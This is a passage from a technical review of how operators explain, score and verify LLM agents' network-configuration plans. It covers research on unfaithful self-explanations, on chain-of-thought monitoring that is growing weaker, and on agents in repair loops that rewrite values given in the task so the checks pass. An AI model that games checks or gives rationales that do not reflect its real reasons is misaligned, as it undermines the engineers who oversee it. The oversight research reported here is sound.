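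### Studies of explanations in networks

A chart of Shapley values for a dozen features and all their pairs is dense. Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Explainability for Next-Generation Networks*, tested whether an LLM could turn such a chart into useful prose. Their numerical model uses 12 features to predict the error rate of a proposed route for light through an optical network. They asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to explain 40 of these predictions, using two prompts for each. The plain prompt contained only the Shapley value of each feature. The richer prompt added the interactions between pairs of features, instructions for reading them, and a fixed structure for the answer.

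Two senior researchers rated the explanations independently, without knowing which prompt had produced which.

| Measure | Plain prompt | Prompt with interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| Scope (covers the most important points) | 88.8% | 95.0% |
| Usefulness, out of 5 | 3.77 | 4.38 |

With 40 explanations and two raters, each percentage is based on 80 ratings, so the gain in correctness amounts to a single rating. The gains in scope and usefulness are larger, but their cause is unclear because the richer prompt added interactions and better instructions at the same time. Both raters were specialists in explaining AI for optical networks, and an engineer on a night shift might score the texts differently.

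In one example, the number of spans (the stretches of fibre that make up the route) had a Shapley value of −0.0033. The value was negative because the route had few spans, which lowered its predicted error rate. With the plain prompt, the LLM wrongly concluded that adding spans would reduce errors, and an engineer who acted on this would have made the route worse. With the richer prompt, the LLM interpreted the value correctly.

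In this study, "correctness" means agreement with the SHAP output, so a text can score 100% and still describe a wrong prediction about the fibre.

Learned radio controllers need a different approach because many of them make decisions too quickly for anyone to read a paragraph about each one. Engineers train these controllers by reinforcement learning, in which the controller tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and learns to choose actions that bring higher rewards. In *SIA*, Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) built an interpreter for controllers that also receive forecasts.

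SIA first puts each KPI into words. If throughput has risen from 12.3 to 15.7 Mbit/s but the forecast has it falling to 9.7, the description becomes "increased, high, forecast to drop". SIA then looks up how often the controller has taken each action when that KPI was in that state. The influence score of KPI k is

ISₖ = D(Pₖ ‖ P̄) × δ,

where Pₖ is the pattern of actions that goes with the KPI's present state, P̄ is the average pattern across all KPIs, D measures how far apart the two are, and δ is larger the better the controller's latest action fits Pₖ. A KPI therefore scores high when its state usually goes with distinctive behaviour and the controller has just behaved that way. The score takes 0.65 milliseconds to compute. SHAP took 141 milliseconds on the same task and LIME, another attribution method, took 159, which is too slow for control loops that run every 10 milliseconds.

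The researchers applied SIA to video streaming, to scheduling users on a base station with many antennas, and to dividing radio capacity among virtual networks. In the scheduling case, they found a fault in the part of the reward that measured fairness. It was based on the total data each user had ever received, so it stopped responding to the controller's actions as those totals grew. As a result, the controller often gave capacity to users who caused interference.

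In the video case, the controller received its bandwidth history and its throughput history in different layouts, and only the bandwidth history included forecasts. The controller had apparently learned to rely on positions in the list, so it gave most weight to throughput figures from the wrong moment. The researchers gave both lists the same layout, added forecasts of throughput and delay, and changed the forecasting model. The average bitrate rose from 1.8% to 9% above that of a controller without forecasts, but this gain cannot be attributed to the new layout alone.

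Nobody rated SIA's explanations for clarity, but they led the researchers to faults worth fixing, which is arguably a better test than a rating. In practice, SIA needs a history of decisions before its scores mean much, its output depends on how finely the engineers divide each KPI into categories, and bad forecasts distort the scores. Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues (2025) had earlier tried a similar method without forecasts in *SymbXRL* and judged its explanations only qualitatively.

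Both tools explain a controller after its training. *inRAN* (2026) argues for controllers that are interpretable by design. *FAROS* (2026), which describes a learned controller that divides radio capacity among virtual networks, reports a result that supports this approach. A fixed rule, consisting of a few thresholds that fit in a dozen lines, earned a higher reward than the learned controller (0.302 against 0.278) and restored service within ten steps in 98% of cases, against 91%. The thresholds suited the evaluation, so the rule had an advantage it might lose on a live network. Even so, an operator should try a readable rule before adopting tools to explain a learned controller.

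### Why a model's own account may be unfaithful

None of these methods explains the LLM's part in the decision. For that, the engineer usually has the rationale that the model wrote alongside the plan. A rationale is faithful if it states what determined the model's output, rather than just sounding plausible.

An LLM generates a rationale the same way it generates any other text, so the rationale does not necessarily match how it produced the plan. Suppose the agent retrieved an old work order for the same 40 cells and copied its list of 12. If asked for reasons, it could still write that the 12 cells have the lowest night-time traffic, because engineers usually give that reason for switching off carriers. This might be true of the cells, even though it is not why the agent chose them.

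Researchers have for years doubted models' explanations of their own decisions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), citing 2023 studies by Turpin and colleagues and by Lanham and colleagues, argues that these explanations are unlikely to come from introspection. It adds that a model can give a coherent justification for a wrong answer and can shape the justification to please the person who asked.

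*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more favourable. It treats an explanation as informative if it helps someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. Other AI models predicted the explaining model's choices 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points more accurately when they had its explanations. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Some explanations still failed. For example, one model explained its decision in a dilemma about whether a car should swerve, then acted against that explanation when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders.

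In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), human participants also predicted a model's behaviour better with its explanations than without them, and felt more confident. The extra confidence is dangerous if it persists when the explanation is wrong.

An explanation can read well without reflecting how the model reached its decision. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit a text so that their own decision about it would change. Larger models did this more reliably. When the prompt guided the models with a rationale, their edits became smaller and closer to what people would have chosen, but changed the decision less often. An operator that tunes its prompts until engineers like the rationales could similarly make them less faithful to the model's decisions without noticing.

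Many models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Because they come first, these steps can look like a record of how the model reached its answer. In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* described this reasoning as a useful but imperfect way to watch for misbehaviour, and warned that that method might be fragile. In March 2026, OpenAI still found it reassuring that models could barely control these steps, as the title of its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* suggests.

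The outlook has since worsened. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicted that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable, partly because they can do more of the work without writing it down. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests new models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

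An operator may not see the model's raw reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed vendors' documentation and found that OpenAI's reasoning models show customers a summary instead of the raw text, and that several Anthropic models omit the reasoning by default. The engineer may therefore be reading a model-written summary of model-written reasoning. The summary can still provide leads for an investigation, but an operator that relies on it as a safeguard could lose that safeguard with the next model update.

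### Testing a stated reason

An operator cannot look inside a commercial LLM, but it can test whether a stated reason affected a proposal. The tests should run on a copy of the agent that has no access to the live network, and should use saved tool results so that nothing changes by accident. In the invented example below, the agent's stated reason for including cell 17 in the plan is that expected traffic is only 6% of what the coverage carrier can handle.

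The engineer first repeats the request unchanged, because models usually choose their words with some randomness. In 20 runs, cell 17 appears in 19 plans and another cell in only nine. The second cell's inclusion in the original plan was therefore largely a matter of chance, however confidently the agent justified it. When results vary like this, the rationale explains only one of several plans the model could have produced, and the operator should leave that cell out or let a solver decide. Reducing the randomness would make the plan repeatable but would not make the agent's reasons any more faithful.

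Next, the engineer changes the traffic figure from 6% to 95% everywhere it occurs in the saved data and runs the request another 20 times. If low traffic really was the reason for including cell 17, the agent should now leave it out of the plan. If cell 17 appears only once or twice, the figure clearly mattered. If it still appears 18 times, the agent has failed the test, because its stated reason did not determine the choice. The agent may have relied on another document that supported the same conclusion, or copied an old plan. Switching off the carrier may still be a good idea, but the operator no longer knows why the agent suggested it.

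Removing the traffic report altogether tests whether the agent will invent a citation. The agent should then ask for the data or state that they are missing, rather than cite the absent report.

These tests need a control. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that deleting a comma can change a model's output, and criticises existing tests of faithfulness on such grounds. The engineer should therefore make a trivial edit, such as renaming the file, and run the request 20 more times. If cell 17 drops out of the plan just as often after the trivial edit as after the change to 95%, the agent is unstable and the test reveals little about its reasons.

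Finally, the operator compares the rationale with what the tools returned. The agent may report that the solver satisfied every constraint when the log shows a timeout, or quote 16% for a cell where the tool returned 61%. A program can find many of these mismatches by comparing numbers and status codes. This failure is the most serious of the three because it means a statement in the rationale is false. The operator should hold the proposal until someone has checked whether the error also affected the plan.

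The comparison with tool results takes little enough computation to run on every proposal. Repeated runs take too much for that, so an operator might use them only when introducing an agent, whenever its model or prompt changes, and on a sample of ordinary nights.

The explanation for including the hospital's cell in the plan could pass every test. The cell's traffic is low, the low traffic did cause the agent to include it, and the rationale matches the log. The explanation is faithful, but the decision is still bad because the agent had no information about the maintenance at the backup site.

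### Should autonomy depend on explanation?

Ameur and colleagues consider black-box AI incompatible with accountability in a working network, and report that TM Forum and the European standards body ETSI treat explainability as a prerequisite for autonomous decisions. The case for explainability is strongest after something has gone wrong, because an operator that cannot say why its network cut off a district can hardly assure a regulator that it will not happen again.

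Others put more weight on controls that work regardless of the model's reasons. *6G Needs Agents* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026) proposes letting agents reason about the network but having interfaces validate every action against policy. In risky conditions, the learned component of the *FAROS* controller proposed a prohibited capacity cut 16.79% of the time. A separate filter replaced every one of those proposals without needing an explanation for them, so the controller executed none.

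The second view is the better guide to what an agent may do without approval. A filter or an independent check of the configuration gives the same result however persuasive the rationale is. By contrast, the evidence on self-explanations supports only partial trust, and visible reasoning is becoming less dependable. If operators granted autonomy on the basis of good explanations, they would also reward agents for writing them, which is a different skill from making good plans.

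But a filter enforces only the rules people have written. The *FAROS* filter reached zero because its developers had defined the prohibited actions in advance, and it would have passed any harmful action they had not thought of. Explanations help engineers find missing rules. SIA's users discovered a badly designed reward that no filter checked for, and an engineer who notices that the maintenance calendar is missing can add it to the agent's sources and write a rule about backup sites.

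An operator can therefore hold a plan back when the model's explanation contradicts the tool log or fails a test in which the engineer alters the evidence. A convincing explanation should not exempt the plan from any check or move it into a class that needs fewer approvals.

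## Showing the operator the change, its effects and its uncertainty

An engineer who must approve an agent's plan usually sees it only through a review screen. If the screen leaves a fact out, the engineer must already know it or think to ask. Cui and colleagues want reviewers to be able to judge whether the supporting data are complete and up to date, and whether the affected part of the network is acceptable. They do not specify what evidence to show a reviewer who is short of time.

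### A review screen for the carrier plan

The layout below shows one way to present the plan to switch off the capacity carrier on 12 of 40 cells, from the top of the screen to the bottom. The figures are invented.

| Element | What the engineer sees | Does it expose the work at the hospital's backup site? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact difference | Capacity carrier on 12 named cells: on → off at 01:00, off → on at 05:00. The other 28 cells do not change. | No |
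| Map of the affected scope | The 12 cells, the neighbours that would take over if one failed, critical sites and planned work | Yes, if the map draws on the maintenance calendar |
| Forecast KPIs | Energy saved: 24 kWh (22 to 25). Peak load on the busiest remaining carrier: 55% (47 to 63%). | No, because the forecast assumes an ordinary night |
| Evidence | Traffic reports for seven nights, fetched at 15:10. Maintenance calendar: not consulted. | It exposes the gap, but not the work itself |
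| Checks | Format: passed. Customer policies: passed. Backup coverage: skipped, no data on planned work. | It exposes the gap, but not the work itself |
| Rollback plan | Switch the 12 carriers back on. Service returns within about three minutes. | No |

The management system should find the changes by comparing the live configuration with the draft, because a model's description of its own change may be wrong. It should also highlight every changed character. *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (Alsamarneh and Alhussein, 2026) gives two commands for a switch port that are identical except that one ends in 10 and the other in 1. The first allows ten devices on the port and the second allows only one, yet a standard measure of text similarity rates the pair 0.933 out of 1. A tired engineer could easily mistake one for the other.

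The map is the only element that could show the maintenance work directly. A map based on telemetry alone is harmful because it marks the backup site as healthy. Even with the calendar connected, the map will not show the work if the software cannot match the booking to the site. Marking the hospital as a critical site helps in either case.

Forecasts need ranges because the same central figure can support opposite decisions. A forecast peak load of 55% leaves spare capacity if the range ends at 63%, but could mean overload if it ends at 110%. *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (2026), a survey, recommends an uncertainty estimate with each prediction, likely causes at the level of a cell or time window, and an indication of how the result would change if the operator adjusted a setting.

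The screen should list every source of evidence that the procedure calls for, including those the agent did not use, because an engineer can easily overlook a calendar that is missing from the list. It should also show how old each item will be when the change is made. For a change at 01:00, traffic reports fetched at 15:10 will be almost ten hours old. A skipped check must not look like a passed one, and any failed or skipped check should also trigger a notice at the top of the screen.

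The agent's rationale and confidence score come last, so that the engineer looks at the change before reading the argument for it.

### Following a satellite along its pass

A low-orbit satellite's coverage moves while the change is in force, so the screen needs a timeline of the pass instead of a map of fixed cells. Each point on the timeline should open a map of the beams at that moment. In the satellite example, the map for 14:22 might show speeds rising from 6 to 10 Mbit/s for terminals in the busier region and falling from 20 to about 14 Mbit/s for those in the quieter region. By 14:26 the quieter region may be out of the satellite's view and no longer affected.

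*From Human Intent to In-Orbit Action* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps its language model on the ground and sends the satellites only small, tested control policies. In one of the paper's examples, a satellite at 700 km is visible to a user at 70° north for about eight minutes. In another, the success rate of Arctic handovers between satellites falls from 99% to under 60% when preparation time drops below 12 seconds. When an automatic check fails, the system alerts a person and attaches the model's reasoning and a replay from the simulation. The replay is useful here because the engineer can see when the link is lost during the satellite's pass.

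The most important figure on the screen is the latest time the engineer can intervene. Suppose the satellite is in contact with the operator's ground station from 14:00 to 14:08 and serves the two regions from 14:20 to 14:27. If sending and confirming a command takes a minute, the countdown must end at 14:07. A countdown to 14:20 would keep running for 13 minutes after the engineer's last chance to act. The screen should also show what happens if the engineer doesn't approve the change (the satellite keeps its present split) and when the satellite's own telemetry was last updated, which may have been at the previous contact.

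*PHOENIX* (2026) proposes that the satellite begin each contact with a short report of the faults it has fixed, the failures it predicts and the problems that need action from the ground, so that the engineer does not have to search raw telemetry before the contact window closes. *Satellite Intelligence* (2026) recommends using preset safety classes to determine who authorises each command, so that the screen can show the approver as soon as the proposal arrives.

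Air traffic control offers a model for the layout. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) proposes a sparse screen showing each aircraft's planned path, the points at which the agent expects to act and the instructions awaiting review. The agent's reasoning appears only on request. Its developers have not yet tested the design with controllers, and a search found no user studies of satellite network displays either.

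### Where a confidence score comes from

Cui and colleagues' design gives each configuration a confidence score, for example from 0 to 100, and lowers the score when telemetry is insufficient. They do not specify how to calculate the score. There are four common methods, which measure different things.

The simplest way to estimate the model's uncertainty is to ask it for a confidence level. The model generates this answer as text too, straight after generating the argument for its own proposal. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence rose with accuracy, but was too high on some tasks, varied too little with difficulty and tended to be rounded to the nearest 5%.

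A second method runs the same request several times and measures agreement. Alsamarneh and Alhussein calculate

s = 1 − [ −Σ p(c) log p(c) ] ÷ log K,

where K is the number of drafts and p(c) is the share of them that are identical to version c. If four of five drafts match, s is 0.69. If all five match, it is 1, even if they all contain the same mistake. An agent that never sees the maintenance calendar could include the hospital's cell in every draft and score 100.

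Token probabilities are the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next piece of text. A high value means that the wording was likely, but does not show that the setting is right. These probabilities can still help locate a problem. In Alsamarneh and Alhussein's tests, uncertainty about values such as port numbers occurred with requests that omitted them, while uncertainty about command words occurred with unclear descriptions of the task. The engineer would supply the missing value in the first case and rephrase the request in the second. Not every vendor gives customers access to these probabilities.

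Finally, a separate estimator, such as a statistical model trained on past proposals and their outcomes or a language model acting as a critic, can judge the finished answer. Saenko, Gajjar and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Confidence Estimation in Telco LLMs via Twin-Pass CoT-Ensembling*, had a model answer a telecom question and then, in separate runs, rate its own reasoning from 1 to 5. In one example, the model generated a false expansion of the abbreviation CSAT and rated itself 5 out of 5. The later runs cut the rating to 1.66 on the false ground that no technical concept in mobile networks has that abbreviation, although CSAT is a method for sharing spectrum between LTE and Wi-Fi.

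These scores run from 0 to 100, but the operator can treat them as probabilities only after defining what counts as correct and comparing many scores with outcomes. The definition matters because a plan that includes the hospital is correct if the test is whether the commands match the request, but wrong if the test is whether a fully informed engineer would have approved it.

### Calibration

A score is calibrated if proposals marked 90% prove correct 90% of the time. Suppose only 78 of 100 proposals marked 90% prove correct. The operator then has 22 wrong proposals instead of the expected 10. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because with 78 correct out of 100, the true rate is probably between 69% and 85%.

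Expected calibration error combines such gaps across the whole scale. The operator sorts N proposals into bins by score and calculates

ECE = Σ (nₘ ÷ N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of proposals in bin m. If another 100 proposals carry a score of 60% and 66 of them prove correct, their gap is 6 points, and the overall error is ½ × 12 + ½ × 6 = 9 points, or 0.09.

A confidence score can have a low calibration error and still not be useful. If a model is right 78% of the time and gives every proposal a score of 78%, its calibration error is zero, but an engineer cannot use the score to decide which proposals to doubt. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) gives a similar warning about models that are usually right and always confident, and notes that the measured error depends on the number of bins.

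Measured calibration on telecom tasks is poor. Saenko and colleagues tested Gemma-3, a family of open models, on multiple-choice questions about telecom standards and software. On the largest set of questions, the 12-billion-parameter version was right 68.5% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.314. This error nearly equals its share of wrong answers, as expected of a model that gives almost every answer full confidence. The repeated self-ratings reduced the error to 0.244 for this version and from 0.255 to 0.172 for the 27-billion-parameter version. The paper's headline improvement of 88% comes from the smallest model, whose reported starting error of 0.80 is hard to reconcile with 69% accuracy and uniformly high confidence.

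Saenko and colleagues suggest accepting answers in the top band of self-ratings without human review. In that band, the two larger models were right 73% and 78% of the time, only about three percentage points above their averages for all questions. At those rates, if an operator followed this advice for configurations, more than one in five of those accepted would be wrong.

Alsamarneh and Alhussein tested agreement between drafts on 198 requests for switch configurations, many of them deliberately vague. Their small, specially trained model matched the reference configuration exactly in 19–24% of drafts. With 30 drafts per request, the calibration error was 0.56–0.59. When the prompt included a template of the right command, accuracy rose to about 67% and the error fell to 0.27–0.28. Agreement was more useful for ranking requests. Setting aside the least certain ones first, rather than at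 random, reduced a summary measure of risk by about 26% without the template and 45% with it. Five drafts worked almost as well as 30. An operator could therefore use agreement to decide which proposals a specialist examines first, but not which ones need no examination.

Both experiments used fairly small models, so they do not give error rates for the best models of late 2026. An operator has to measure its own agent anyway, and can then correct the scores. The simplest method is to replace each score with the success rate observed in its bin, so that the screen shows 78 instead of 90. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists this and other recalibration methods, and reports that calibration is worse on more complex tasks and on tasks unlike those in the training data. At one plan a night, collecting 100 outcomes for a single bin takes more than three months, and the operator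 must start again when it replaces the model.

### Ranges with a guarantee

Conformal prediction turns past forecasting errors into a range around the next forecast. Suppose the operator has 99 earlier forecasts of a carrier's peak load, none of them used to train the forecasting model. It sorts the errors by size and finds that the 90th smallest is 8 percentage points. If tonight's forecast is 55%, the 90% range runs from 47% to 63%. The method needs no assumption about how the forecasting model works, but an inaccurate model produces wide ranges.

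Such ranges are guaranteed to contain the true value at least 90% of the time on average, but not for every kind of night. If one night in 15 has a festival, the ranges could contain the true value on 95% of ordinary nights and only 20% of festival nights and still average 90%.

The guarantee also requires the past nights and tonight to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Networks often break this condition because operators add cells and update software, customers change their habits, and the agent's own decisions alter the traffic it later forecasts. Recent errors are more relevant than old ones, but using only recent errors leaves a smaller sample.

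The range can also be unreliable if the logs omit something that influenced the controller's choice. *Confounding-Valid Conformal Inference for Counterfactual KPIs in Wireless Networks* (Qchohi, Moysen Cortes and Zecchin, 2026) simulates a base station whose controller chose between two ways of sharing capacity among eight users. An existing conformal method produced ranges intended to have a 90% chance of containing the amount of data that would have remained unsent under a given choice. The ranges contained the true amount about 91% of the time when the controller relied only on logged measurements, but only about 78% of the time when it relied entirely on the amount of free capacity, which the logs omitted.

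The hospital could cause the same problem. If engineers have always left its capacity carrier on during work at the backup site, the logs contain switch-offs only from nights when the backup was available. A range based on those nights would look reliable but be too optimistic for tonight.

Qchohi and colleagues restored average coverage to at least 90% by combining 7,000 ordinary records with 50 from trials in which the system chose at random. Coverage still varied with the records used, and for one of the two choices it fell below 87.5% in 23 to 30% of repetitions. An operator might accept random trials on ordinary cells, but probably not on cells serving a hospital.

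Related methods can limit how often an agent acts wrongly. Kourtis and Xilouris (2026), in *Type-Safe Decision Frameworks for Agentic 5G Control*, tested models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the neighbouring cells that could take over a phone's connection. The model acts only when its confidence is above a threshold. The researchers set this threshold from labelled past decisions so that no more than 5% of all decisions are both acted on and wrong. This requires at least 19 labelled examples for each type of decision, because the method counts the risk as 1 ÷ (n + 1) even when there are no errors in n examples, which is 5% when n is 19.

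On familiar data, the gates kept to the limit apart from small deviations that the researchers attribute to chance. However, a model can meet the limit even when most of its actions are wrong. One general-purpose model, asked whether a service was breaching its agreed performance, acted on about 5% of cases, and its action was wrong in 4.4% of all cases. When the data changed, its risk rose to 19.9%, about four times the limit.

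Another model, trained to choose where to hand over a phone, nearly always gave its handover answer even when the researchers asked which neighbouring cell was the most heavily loaded. The gate let it act wrongly in 80% of these cases. The operator should therefore check that it calibrated the gate for the type of proposal in question before relying on the threshold.

A diagnosis screen may have room for only a fixed number of possible causes. In *Post-Hoc Conformal Prediction for Reliable Wireless Communications*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let such practical limits determine the set of candidates, then estimate the probability that it omits the right answer. They applied the method to detecting interference, locating devices and choosing radio beams.

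### How people read these displays

There is little evidence on how network staff read review screens. Rezaei and colleagues showed an example dashboard with a written explanation beside the charts, but did not test it with operators.

In the largest study with network engineers, *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?*, Nakamura and Eguchi (2026) gave a chatbot to 105 engineers who were building and running the network for Interop Tokyo 2025, a large Japanese technology exhibition. The chatbot could search documents, read tickets and query devices, but not change them. Participants rated 389 of its 4,007 responses, and 68.1% of the ratings were positive. Since they chose which responses to rate, this figure may not represent the rest. In one case, the chatbot listed tickets that did not exist.

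Equipment vendors' specialists, who had received only slides about the chatbot, rated 14 of 32 responses (44%) positively, compared with about 70% for the other groups. They tended to ask for things the chatbot could not do. A review screen should state which systems the agent can reach, so that an engineer does not assume, for example, that it has checked the maintenance calendar when it has no access to it.

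The closest experiment on displays comes from drone security. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people with experience of AI or machine learning to judge 20 alerts about possible attacks on a drone network. The detection system was right on 14 alerts and wrong on six. Participants saw the system's verdict with no explanation, with a dashboard of charts, or with a chatbot that explained the same evidence.

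| Measure | No explanation | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Agreement with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Kept a correct first judgment when the system was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Both kinds of explanation raised accuracy, but anyone who accepted every verdict would have scored 70%. The explanations mainly led people to agree with a system that was usually right. When the system was wrong, people gave up correct judgments far more often, especially with the chatbot. Operators employ reviewers to catch those cases, which is a good reason to put the agent's rationale at the bottom of the screen and let the engineer examine the change first.

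Studies in other fields show that a clear display may have no effect or an unwanted one. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026), ships' officers found a simulated assistant's output easy to understand but were unlikely to change their decisions because of it. *AnomalyExplainer Explainable AI for LLM-based anomaly detection using BERTViz and Captum* (2025) tested software that explains anomalies in logs, and seven of the 13 users did not use its charts or did not find them useful.

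The closest parallel in other control rooms is GridOptions, a tool that offers power-grid operators several plans for relieving an overloaded line. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes it as one of the first AI-based decision aids in a grid control room, but does not measure how well operators read its display. Offering alternatives would suit the carrier plan, since a version that excludes the hospital saves 22 kWh instead of 24.

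*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that expert users became significantly less confident in their decisions when a scheduling tool also displayed uncertainty. The paper describes this as a possible drawback, although lower confidence is appropriate if the tool is often wrong. It suggests testing displays that use frequencies. On the carrier screen, "22 of the last 100 plans with this score were wrong" could replace "90% confident", and an engineer could understand it without knowing about calibration.

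## Checking a configuration before it is applied

Programs check the draft carrier plan before an engineer sees it, and the review screen lists which checks passed, failed or were skipped. The least demanding check runs first, so the later ones, which need more knowledge of the network, only run on well-formed drafts.

| Check | Compares the draft with | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | The YANG model | Malformed output and most invented parameters | Valid values that are wrong for this network |
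| Permissions | The agent's access rules | Changes outside the agent's role | Harmful changes within that role |
| Parameter ranges | The operator's engineering limits | Extreme values and many wrong units | Sensible values on the wrong cell |
| Standing policies | The operator's policy records | Conflicts with recorded rules | Rules that nobody recorded |
| Formal verification | A computed model of where traffic goes | Routing and filtering errors across several devices | Radio conditions and equipment faults |

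Suppose the energy agent's plan contains this entry, in an invented format:

```
{ "cell": 31, "carrier": "capacity", "state": "off",
  "start": "01:00", "duration": 4 }
```

The YANG model requires a known cell, a valid carrier and state, a start time, and a duration in whole minutes from 1 to 1,440. The entry meets all these conditions. It also passes the permission check, since the access rules bar the agent from the hospital's and station's cells but not from cell 31. The range check rejects it because the switch-off would last four minutes and the operator's minimum is an hour. The agent corrects the value to 240 and resubmits the entry. It then fails the policy check, because cell 31 covers the track north of the station and the operator requires two active carriers along the railway at all hours.

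A schema can also link one setting to another. In an example from *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (Lin, Zhou and Yu, 2025), an agent assigns an address to switch port Ethernet4. The YANG model has a "must" condition requiring any port with an address to appear in the switch's list of interfaces. The validator returns the failed condition as an error message, the agent adds an entry to the list, and the configuration then passes. The printed entry names Ethernet176, which should not satisfy the condition for Ethernet4, so the example probably contains a misprint.

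A well-formed command can still go to the wrong machine. In *Approach for the Network Configuration of Wireless Systems*, Fricke and Jasperneite (2026) asked a small model for a command to register a new base station with a commercial 5G system. The model got the station's name, type and addresses right, but it directed the command to "localhost", the computer the engineer would run it on, instead of the 5G system. The request did not mention the system's address, so a check that every requested item appears in the output would miss the error. To catch it, the operator has to compare the command's destination with its inventory.

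Some policies concern the order of steps. *LLM-Driven Approach for Safe and Secure Network Management by Design* (2026) describes rules of the form "a before b", such as validation before deployment. A program tests these rules by comparing the positions of the two steps in the plan. In the energy example, phones have to move to the coverage carrier before the capacity carrier is switched off. A plan that reverses these steps ends in the same configuration but drops calls.

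### Verifying where traffic can go

Some faults appear only when the configurations of several devices interact. Batfish reads all the configurations, computes the routes each router would choose, and from these works out where packets would go without sending any. Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, use it to test four kinds of requirement:

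- Reachability: traffic from router r can reach the address range p.
- Isolation: traffic from r cannot reach p.
- Waypointing: traffic from r to p always passes through router w, which might host a firewall.
- Load balancing: traffic from r to p uses n paths.

For each address range p, the software builds a graph with an arrow from every router to the next one on the route to p. Reachability holds for a router r if the graph has a path from r to p, and isolation holds if it has none. Waypointing through a router w holds if removing w leaves no path from r to p.

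In an invented example, an operator keeps contractors' laptops (10.20.5.0/24) away from the management ports of its base stations (10.9.0.0/16). The rest of the office network (10.20.0.0/16) needs access to those ports. An agent writes this filter:

```
10 permit 10.20.0.0/16 -> 10.9.0.0/16
20 deny   10.20.5.0/24 -> 10.9.0.0/16
```

Both lines are valid, but the router applies the first line that matches. Every contractor's address also falls within the range in line 10, so line 20 never takes effect. A hurried reviewer might see the deny rule for contractors and miss the fault. A verifier given the isolation requirement returns a counterexample, such as a packet from 10.20.5.7 that reaches 10.9.0.1. Swapping the two lines fixes the fault.

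The size of a change in the text is a poor indicator of its effect. In the networks that Protogeros and colleagues built, the faults on average altered 0.44% of configuration lines but changed 6.8% of the requirements. In the worst case, they changed almost half of the requirements.

The result depends on how well the tool models the routers. Protogeros and colleagues note that verification tools cover a limited set of protocols and can model complex behaviour inaccurately. *Astragalus* (2026) gives examples from a tool that repairs production networks without an LLM. Its simulator covers routing protocols but not other forwarding settings such as address translation. If a router never announces a route because the command to do so is missing, the tool's tests cannot trace the fault to any line of the configuration.

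Batfish also doesn't model radio. Switching off a carrier changes no route, so the energy plan would pass however badly it harmed coverage. The closest equivalent check for that plan is the solver's constraint that each cell's traffic must fit on its remaining carriers. A simulation can test effects that the constraint leaves out. *AI-driven Intent-Based Networking Approach for Self-configuration of Next Generation Networks* (Hossain and Aljoby, 2026) treats it as an open question which properties developers can guarantee before deployment, such as valid syntax and consistency with existing intents, and which need evidence from the running network.

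### Returning failures to the model

When a draft fails, the software can send the error back to the model for another attempt. *GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis* (2025) describes such a repair loop. The verifier sets up the target network in an isolated environment, applies the draft, and returns a pass or fail result with a report. The agent converts each failure into a constraint for the next prompt. If an interface is missing, the constraint specifies where to attach it. If two neighbouring routers fail to connect, the constraint defines the neighbour and the required parameters. The loop ends when a draft passes.

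In *RAG-driven Multi-Agent LLM Framework with Task Decomposition for Beyond 5G Auto-Configuration*, Sarıdaş, Salan and colleagues (2026) divide each configuration into segments and regenerate only the faulty ones, which saves computation and leaves the correct segments unchanged. The loop of checking and correcting also needs a limit. The system in *Network Self-Configuration based on Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (Lira, Caicedo and Da Fonseca, 2025) stops after a maximum number of attempts, and Hossain and Aljoby would refer to the operator any conflicts that the software cannot resolve.

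Repair loops push the model towards whatever passes the checks, which may differ from what the engineer asked for. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents sometimes rewrote values given in the task. One agent replaced the specified link addresses with its own. The resulting configuration was coherent but failed the tests that depended on the original addresses. In the energy example, an empty plan would satisfy every check in the table. The software should therefore reject any draft that changes the values in the request and test whether the plan still saves energy.

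A repair can also break something that worked before, so each new draft has to go through all the checks again. Each attempt also gives a faulty draft another chance to pass the checks. If the checks miss 5% of faulty drafts and the model produces five independent faulty drafts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The review screen should therefore show how many attempts the agent needed.

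### How often generated configurations are wrong

Published tests differ so much in difficulty that their results do not form a ranking.

| Test | Task | Size | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Configure a small data-centre network | 13 requests, three runs each | 76.9% correct |
| Lira and colleagues | Write router commands with a small model | 99 requests | 57% correct syntax, 74% met the goal |
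| Sarıdaş and colleagues | Configure a simulated 5G base station | 10 prompts, 2,000 configurations | 94.4% successful |
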